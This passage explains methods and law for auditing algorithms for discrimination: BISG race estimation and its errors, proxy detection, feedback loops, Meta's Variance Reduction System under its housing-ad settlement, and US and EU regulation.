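Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, leaving out other groups. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67 per cent. The applicant's cousin has the same surname but lives in a suburb that is home to 0.5 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are now 0.2 and 0.6, so the probability that the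 cousin is Black is only 25 per cent.

Many auditors then give each person the most probable label, so the cousin counts as white even if she is Black. In Xin and colleagues' data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, a version of the method that also used first names labelled 32 per cent of Black voters as white and 7 per cent of white voters as Black. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of people have surnames that don't appear in the census table. For them, the surname part of the calculation uses the national average.

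These errors can make a gap look smaller or larger. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans, and the lender approves 50 per cent of the Black applicants and 70 per cent of the white ones. The auditor's method mislabels 300 of the Black applicants as white and 100 of the white applicants as Black. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured gap shrinks because each labelled group mixes Black and white applicants. But the measured gap grows if the mislabelled Black applicants live in richer areas, where the lender approves 70 per cent of them, and the mislabelled white applicants live in poorer areas, where it approves 40 per cent of them.

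| | True figures | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors that follow wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among "Black" applicants | 50% | 52.5% | 41.3% |
| Approved among "white" applicants | 70% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Gap | 20 points | 12.5 points | 31.3 points |

Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was estimated. The blending of groups alone would have cut the measured gap to $1.71, but the errors also varied with the make-up and wealth of each area, which widened it. The study assigned everyone the average premium for their postcode, age and sex, so the premiums it compared depended unusually heavily on address. *STRATA* (2025) reports that Greenwald and colleagues found that errors in BISG distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by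 up to 43 per cent.

An audit can keep the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race. The applicant in the example would then count as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that probabilities can allow unbiased estimates where fixed labels introduce bias. Using probabilities does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, however. One leading correction, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area.

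That assumption fails for many married women. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) used voter files from six states that record race. The version with first names correctly identified 64.8 per cent of Asian men but only 55.2 per cent of Asian women, many of whom had taken the surname of a husband of another race. These women also differed politically from other Asian women, and BIRDiE's estimate of the gap between Asian men's and women's party preferences was nearly twice the real one. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 10.9 to 50.6 per cent.

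Dasanaike gives a formula for the resulting bias when an auditor weights people by their probabilities:

bias = *m*(1 − *m*)(*q* − *p*)*d* ÷ (*mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*)

Here *m* is the share of women in a group who have the surname of a husband from another group, *p* is the average probability the method gives them of belonging to their own group, *q* is the same average for the group's other women, and *d* is the difference in outcomes between the two sets of women. In Dasanaike's data, *m* is about 0.13 for Asian women. If *p* is 0.15, *q* is 0.65 and *d* is 10 points, the bias is about 1 point. An auditor could ignore a bias of that size if the gap were 20 points, but not if it were 2.

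Using location alone is cruder. *Targeted Ads* (Bui, Chang and McIlwain, 2022) used postcodes as a stand-in for race when comparing search ads in New York and Los Angeles. This can reveal differences between neighbourhoods but not between Black and white people in the same one. Whatever method auditors use, they should ask a sample of people for their race, if the law allows it, and measure how the method's errors relate to the outcome.

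### Finding a proxy inside a model

BISG works because surnames and addresses are proxies for race, and a model can use the same link. An auditor who has the model, its inputs and a sample of people whose group she knows can look for proxies by first training a second model to predict people's group from the inputs. If the second model does no better than guessing, the inputs probably reveal little about group, though a more powerful model might still find something. If it does better, she checks which inputs its predictions depend on. She then changes those inputs one at a time in the original model and records how far the score moves.

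In a model that adds up weighted inputs, each input's contribution to the gap between two groups' average scores is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that input.

| Input | True of group A | True of group B | Points in the score | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north of the city | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Owns a car | 60% | 40% | 15 | 3 points |
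| Has a certificate | 50% | 45% | 20 | 1 point |

Address predicts an applicant's group far better than any other input, but the model gives it no weight, so removing it would not change the scores. The certificate has the largest effect on any one score, but the groups hold it at nearly the same rate. Car ownership accounts for three of the four points separating the groups' scores. An auditor who looked only at correlations with group would have wrongly blamed address. She still has to find out whether the job requires a car, which these figures don't show.

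The second stage has to change the input, not just compare people who already differ on it. Tschantz distinguishes conditioning on an input (looking at the people who have a certain value) from intervening on it (setting the value and leaving everything else alone). Suppose 60 per cent of car owners and 35 per cent of other applicants have the certificate. Car owners then score 20 points more on average, 15 for the car and 5 because more of them have the certificate. Changing only the car column gives the correct figure of 15.

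Prices can correlate with customers' income even when the software doesn't set them by income. *Wall Street Journal* reporters changed the location stored in their browser to each of 42,000 US postcodes in turn and found that the office supplier Staples offered discounts in some of them. Those areas were richer on average, but *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts that most of the variation came from a rule that gave a discount to customers within about 20 miles of a competitor's shop. People in poorer areas still paid more, which may matter legally, but removing income data would not have helped them.

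Proxies are harder to isolate when many inputs overlap. Changing one of ten similar columns may barely affect the score because the other nine carry the same information, so the auditor should also change related columns together. Some changes create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience, and the model's scores for them are little guide to how it treats real people.

A proxy can be a visual feature, such as make-up, rather than a column in a dataset. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues tested several classifiers similar to those in *Gender Shades* and suggested that the classifiers had learned from pictures of celebrities to treat make-up as a sign that someone was a woman. They argued that a shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training pictures, which had seemed the obvious cause of the errors in *Gender Shades*, was not the reason. Checking correlations between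 columns would not have revealed the role of make-up, so the researchers needed a guess about the mechanism and a way to test it.

### Detecting a feedback loop

A single audit measures a gap on one day. A 10-point gap may be growing from 5 points last year or shrinking from 20. The audit's records may also come only from cases the system selected, in which case the audit misses the same cases the system does.

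Repeating the audit with the same test cases shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Suppose three audits, one after each round of retraining, find gaps of 4, 8 and 11 points. The growth slowed from 4 points to 3, so in the earlier equation, next error = *a* × current error + *b*, *a* is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and *b* is 5. The gap would settle at 5 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 20 points. But this forecast is very sensitive to small differences in the results. If the third audit had found a gap of 10 points, the gap would settle at 12, and if it had found 12, the gap would keep growing. Three audits are enough to warn of a growing gap but not to predict where it will settle.

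A growing gap doesn't prove there is a feedback loop, because the applicants or the job market may have changed. To find out, the company can run a second copy of the system that never retrains on its own results. If the gap grows only in the copy that retrains, a loop is the likely cause. Ordinary A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of its software to different users, can miss the loop if both versions learn from the same pool of data, as may have happened in the Los Angeles policing trial.

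Random decisions reveal outcomes that auditors would not see if the model made every decision. A lender that approves a few applicants by lottery, as described earlier, can keep those loans out of training and use them as a test set. If the model is much more accurate on the loans it chose than on the lottery loans, the records of its own choices have overstated its accuracy.

A company can get much of the same benefit by recording the chance it gave each person of being selected. Suppose a job site shows a vacancy to all of the 2,000 women its model rates as likely applicants and to a random 5 per cent of the other 8,000. In the first group, 200 women apply. In the second, 20 of the 400 who saw the ad apply. Each of those 20 represents 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 women, so about 400 women in the second group would have applied if they had all seen the ad. Without the random 5 per cent, the site would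 have missed about two-thirds of the interested women without knowing it. The estimate of 400 has a margin of error of about 170 either way, and the method does not work for anyone whose chance of selection was zero.

Simulation is the only way to look years ahead. The auditor feeds a model's outputs back to it through artificial users or districts and retrains it many times. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about how people react, as the disputes over the policing simulations showed. Still, researchers use simulation too rarely. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies of recommenders tested their methods offline without updating the model.

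### Audit laws and access in practice

New York City was early to require audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine each tool every year, and must publish selection rates and ratios by sex, race and the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require audits to cover age or disability. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer decides for itself whether its tools meet that definition.

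In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them. An employer with a bad ratio has an incentive to decide that its tool falls outside the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Even full compliance would produce only yearly selection rates, which can't identify a proxy and provide little evidence about a feedback loop.

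The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The law doesn't cover makers of hiring or lending software. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request these platforms' and search engines' internal data to study risks that include discrimination. In principle, they could ask for logs of who saw which job ads, which auditors can't get with fake accounts. Researchers already had a right to study public data, but in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers.

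Elsewhere auditors mostly depend on methods that the companies forbid. Facebook's terms prohibit both fake accounts and automated data collection. In 2020 a US court ruled for researchers who feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law if they breached such terms to test for discrimination. Bui and colleagues call the case a landmark. A company can still close an auditor's accounts, and Facebook cut off researchers at New York University who were studying political ad targeting. Advertiser accounts continue to give auditors useful access, and outside researchers used them to test Meta's correction to its ad delivery.

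Systems also change between tests. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were live for 16 hours, so a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed them. An auditor should therefore record the date, the version and the full prompt.

Reusing the same test cases makes audit results comparable, but a developer who knows the cases can train the model to pass them. Törnberg suspects this may already have happened with names. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some cases secret and replacing the ones they publish.

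## What regulators have required and whether it worked

An audit can show that a system treats groups differently, but someone with legal power usually has to make the company change it. In the United States, the federal government did this with Meta's housing ads. A federal housing official filed a complaint in August 2018, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and filed a settlement the same day.

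The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. That is a trivial sum for Meta, so the settlement mattered mainly for the changes it required.

Meta's settlement with the Justice Department required it to withdraw a tool that let housing advertisers target people who resembled their existing customers, and to keep active housing ads in a searchable public library. The hardest requirement was to build a system that would bring the audience that saw each housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser had targeted. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on how much closer, and they did. If the new system had fallen short, the Justice Department would have gone back to court. The four-year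 settlement ran until 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls its solution the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. "Variance" here means the gap between two breakdowns of an ad's audience by sex or race, not the usual statistical measure.

The first breakdown is the eligible ratio. It covers everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and it weights each person by the number of ads they saw. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit the targeting, and in the past month each man saw 400 ads and each woman saw 600. The eligible ratio for women is then 60 per cent, although women are only half of the people. The second breakdown is the delivery ratio, which is each group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

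variance = ½ × Σ |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 50 per cent for each sex and men receive 60 per cent of the impressions, both differences are 0.1, so the variance is 0.1, or 10 per cent. Moving a tenth of all impressions from men to women would reduce the variance to zero. For race, the sum has four terms: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers tried to shrink this number. The system takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with BISG. It updates the totals after each batch of impressions and adds random noise to them to make any individual's estimated race harder to work out.

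A neural network determines whether to raise a housing ad's bid when the ad competes for space on a user's screen. It receives a numerical summary of the user's behavior on the platform and data on which groups have had too few impressions of the ad so far. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race. During training, it learns from batch totals. If women have had too few impressions and a batch of ten goes to seven women and three men, the batch scores 7 − 3 = 4. Over many batches, the network learns which kinds of user tend to raise the score.

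Meta's remedy can work only if the summaries of behaviour contain information about sex and race. It therefore relies on proxies, much as a model that isn't given sex or race does when it discriminates.

The system then changes the bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality

In the first auction example, the ad was worth 0.20 + 0.05 when the user was a woman, and lost to a rival ad worth 0.30. Applying a multiplier of 1.3 to the first term would raise the total to 0.26 + 0.05, or 0.31, enough to win. Meta set the real multiplier at a level that, on past data, would have put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40 per cent of the time. Separate networks handle sex and race, and the bid rises only if both select an increase. The new impressions then feed into the next measurement, forming another feedback loop, which Meta designed to reduce an error.

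Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system on live ads for two weeks. When the system could both raise and lower bids, the share of ads with a variance above 10 per cent fell by 76 per cent for sex and 54 per cent for race. When it could only raise bids, the share fell by 54 per cent for sex and 30 per cent for race. These are relative figures, so if 20 ads in 100 had been over the limit for sex, about five would still have been over it with the version that could do both.

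### The targets and the official check

The settlement set coverage targets, meaning the share of housing ads that had to stay within a given variance. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that, by the end of that year, 91.7 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10 per cent by sex, and 81.0 per cent had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Slightly lower targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions.

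The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it. The table combines figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from Guidehouse's first report and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | First target | First result | Later target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
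| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods. But Guidehouse ran no ads itself. It worked from totals for each ad that Meta had supplied, and used made-up data to check that Meta's code calculated correctly. Its tests on the made-up data also showed that coverage depends on the probability the software requires before it assigns someone a race. Meta sets this at 50 per cent, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice. The check is therefore good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed numbers correctly, but weaker evidence that those numbers describe who actually saw the ads, particularly by race.

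### An independent test

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, summarises for lawyers an evaluation that researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California carried out without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta can reject housing ads that an advertiser fails to declare, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They did 36 paired runs, covering every combination of six ads, two attributes (sex and race) and three audiences. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of 20 dollars.

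The variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 race tests without the VRS and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5 per cent. The variance by sex needed much less correction, since it was already below 5 per cent for 15 of the 18 undeclared ads.

The race result relies on a partly circular comparison. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS on, then compared those same ads with that average. They did find other support for the estimate. It put the Black share of the eligible audience at 42 per cent, and Black people made up about 43 per cent of the accounts that Meta had matched to the uploaded list of voters. An error of one point would not explain a drop of that size.

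Advertisers, rather than Meta, pay for this improvement. With the VRS on, the average ad reached 9.82 per cent fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02 per cent on average. This is probably because the ad has to win some auctions it would otherwise have lost and forgo others it could have won cheaply.

The researchers also compared the VRS with a much simpler method, which split the 20 dollars equally between four campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group for the same money. An equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and an ordinary landlord or employer couldn't copy the method, because Meta forbids targeting housing and job ads by sex. But Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, so the extra cost seems to come from the VRS's design rather than from fairness itself.

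Meta had also extended the VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads. The researchers tested this with the hair product ad. When they did not declare a category, the audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black. That share was 43 to 44 per cent, close to the eligible ratio, when they declared it as a housing ad, but 55 to 60 per cent when they declared it as a job or credit ad. This was only one ad, shown to three audiences, and Meta has published no targets for job and credit ads. Still, the obvious difference between the categories is that a court could enforce the target for housing.

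### What the settlement's terms allowed

Some of the weaknesses are in the agreement itself, which measures delivery by impressions rather than people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad.

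The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it receives, so Meta could have met them without changing how it delivered its largest ads. They allow 19 per cent of ads to miss the 10 per cent limit for race. When the researchers looked at nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 78.9 per cent of all impressions. Impressions may be less concentrated among housing ads, and there is no evidence that Meta exempted large ads, but a target based on impressions would have closed this loophole.

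The terms also did not forbid levelling down, which means closing a gap by taking something from the better-off group and giving nothing to the other. This happened in four of the six paired runs of the hair product ad, where both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the VRS on. That hardly matters for a hair product, but if the ad were for a flat to rent, the remedy would have helped nobody.

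Ebadolahi adds that the VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits. Ignoring combinations can hide the complete exclusion of a group. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all equally active, and an ad goes only to Black men and white women. Half of the impressions go to women and half to Black users, so both variances are zero, yet no Black woman has seen the ad.

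Meta makes modest claims about its fairness work. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), a Meta vice-president, calls approaches to fairness "still evolving" and says the company could not wait for a consensus before acting. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta accepts that people's clicks can reflect historical injustice, and gives the example of women who show less interest in physics because they have had fewer role models. Meta thereby concedes much of the argument against relevance as a defence.

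According to the same paper, Meta also set out to remove two kinds of input for housing, job and credit ads shown to people in the United States and Canada: those that use the protected traits people report and those whose names suggest such traits. As with the lender that deletes its column for race, this leaves in place any proxy whose name doesn't suggest a protected trait.

### After the oversight ended

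A Justice Department page last updated in January 2025 lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from the end of 2024. It is not clear from Meta's public pages whether the company has kept the VRS running since its obligation to do so ended in June 2026.

Meta's rules for advertisers are still in place. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's help page on housing, job and finance ads and found two trivial edits. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* still requires US advertisers to declare such ads and to use only approved targeting options. But Meta could stop adjusting bids without changing either page. The best way to check whether it has stopped would be to repeat the paired test, which costs 40 dollars a pair.

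The Justice Department promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations while the settlement lasted, and gave up its claims over what Meta had done before the settlement. Neither term appears to protect Meta from a case about its conduct after June 2026, though the department may not want to bring one.

### The Dutch and French rulings

The European cases depended on which side had to prove what. Global Witness could show that its job ads had reached mostly women or mostly men, but not why, because only Meta could examine the software. European equality law allows for this. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that there was none or, if the alleged discrimination is indirect, that the practice served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

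In the Dutch ruling of February 2025, the test results were enough to shift the burden of proof to Meta, and Meta did not meet it. A company in that position has to disclose enough about its system to offer another explanation, and can't just point out that outsiders have failed to identify the cause. The French watchdog also found indirect discrimination in its October 2025 ruling, which Meta rejected.

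Global Witness did not target its job ads by sex, and the skew arose in delivery. Meta has long stressed that it doesn't let employers in several European countries target job ads by sex. That is true, but restricting targeting doesn't address skew that arises in delivery.

Neither ruling was legally binding on Meta. The Dutch institute issues opinions and the French watchdog issues recommendations, so complainants who want an order or damages have to go to court. A judge may give weight to such a ruling but can reach a different conclusion.

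Meta's VRS might help in the Netherlands, although Meta announced it only for the United States and Canada. Its race estimates depend on US census data, but the part that deals with sex uses people's profiles and could presumably work in the Netherlands. The American test on job ads suggests that the VRS would need a binding target to make much difference.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

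The administration that settled with Meta was willing to sue over the effects of an algorithm. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified unequal effects in programmes that receive its funding.

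The order's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. The argument has some merit, since a nervous employer whose accurate model fails the four-fifths test might respond with a quota, even though it could defend the model in court. But disparate impact law also gives companies a reason to look for an equally good method with less unequal effects, and such methods sometimes exist, as Obermeyer's team showed with the hospital software.

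Supporters of the doctrine reply that a ban on intentional discrimination covers little of the discrimination that software causes. The lender that sorted applicants by postcode did not intend to discriminate, and the claims that survived in *Mobley v. Workday* were for disparate impact. This seems the stronger argument for most of the mechanisms described so far, because they need no intent.

How much an agency can undo depends on where each rule comes from.

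| Field | Source of the disparate impact rule | What remains if agencies withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 | Applicants and employees can still sue |
| Housing | The Supreme Court read it into the Fair Housing Act in 2015 | Tenants, buyers and campaign groups can still sue |
| Lending | Agency rules and some lower courts' reading of the statute | Borrowers can sue, but courts may decide that the statute doesn't cover effects |
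| Federally funded programmes | Agency rules | Very little, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private people can't sue under these rules |

Private lawsuits are less effective than agency enforcement at uncovering discrimination because an applicant rarely knows that software rejected her, let alone how it treated other applicants. An agency can demand the records before it decides whether to sue.

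States can fill part of the gap. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts 2.5 million dollars. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. Federal lending regulators were giving up this kind of proxy case.

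### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with the causes of discrimination more directly than any of these measures. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, placing targeted job ads and judging whether people are creditworthy. The list does not include ordinary search results, cosmetics ads or housing ads.

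Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take steps to correct them. The article also allows developers to use sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough, and under strict conditions on security and deletion.

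Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. The wording fits a model that updates itself every night better than a hiring model that a company freezes and replaces a year later with one trained on the people the first model selected, though Article 10 should apply to the replacement's data. Some loops may fall outside both articles. For example, women may stop applying because a system keeps rejecting them, and this can happen even if the records are accurate and the model has learned nothing since its release.

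Neither article sets a numerical limit like the VRS's 10 per cent. "Sufficiently representative" and "as far as possible" are open to interpretation, and technical standards and regulators will have to define them. That flexibility could help, since a single limit would not work well for both hiring and lending, but it also makes it easier for a company to claim that it has complied.

The Act originally required these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.
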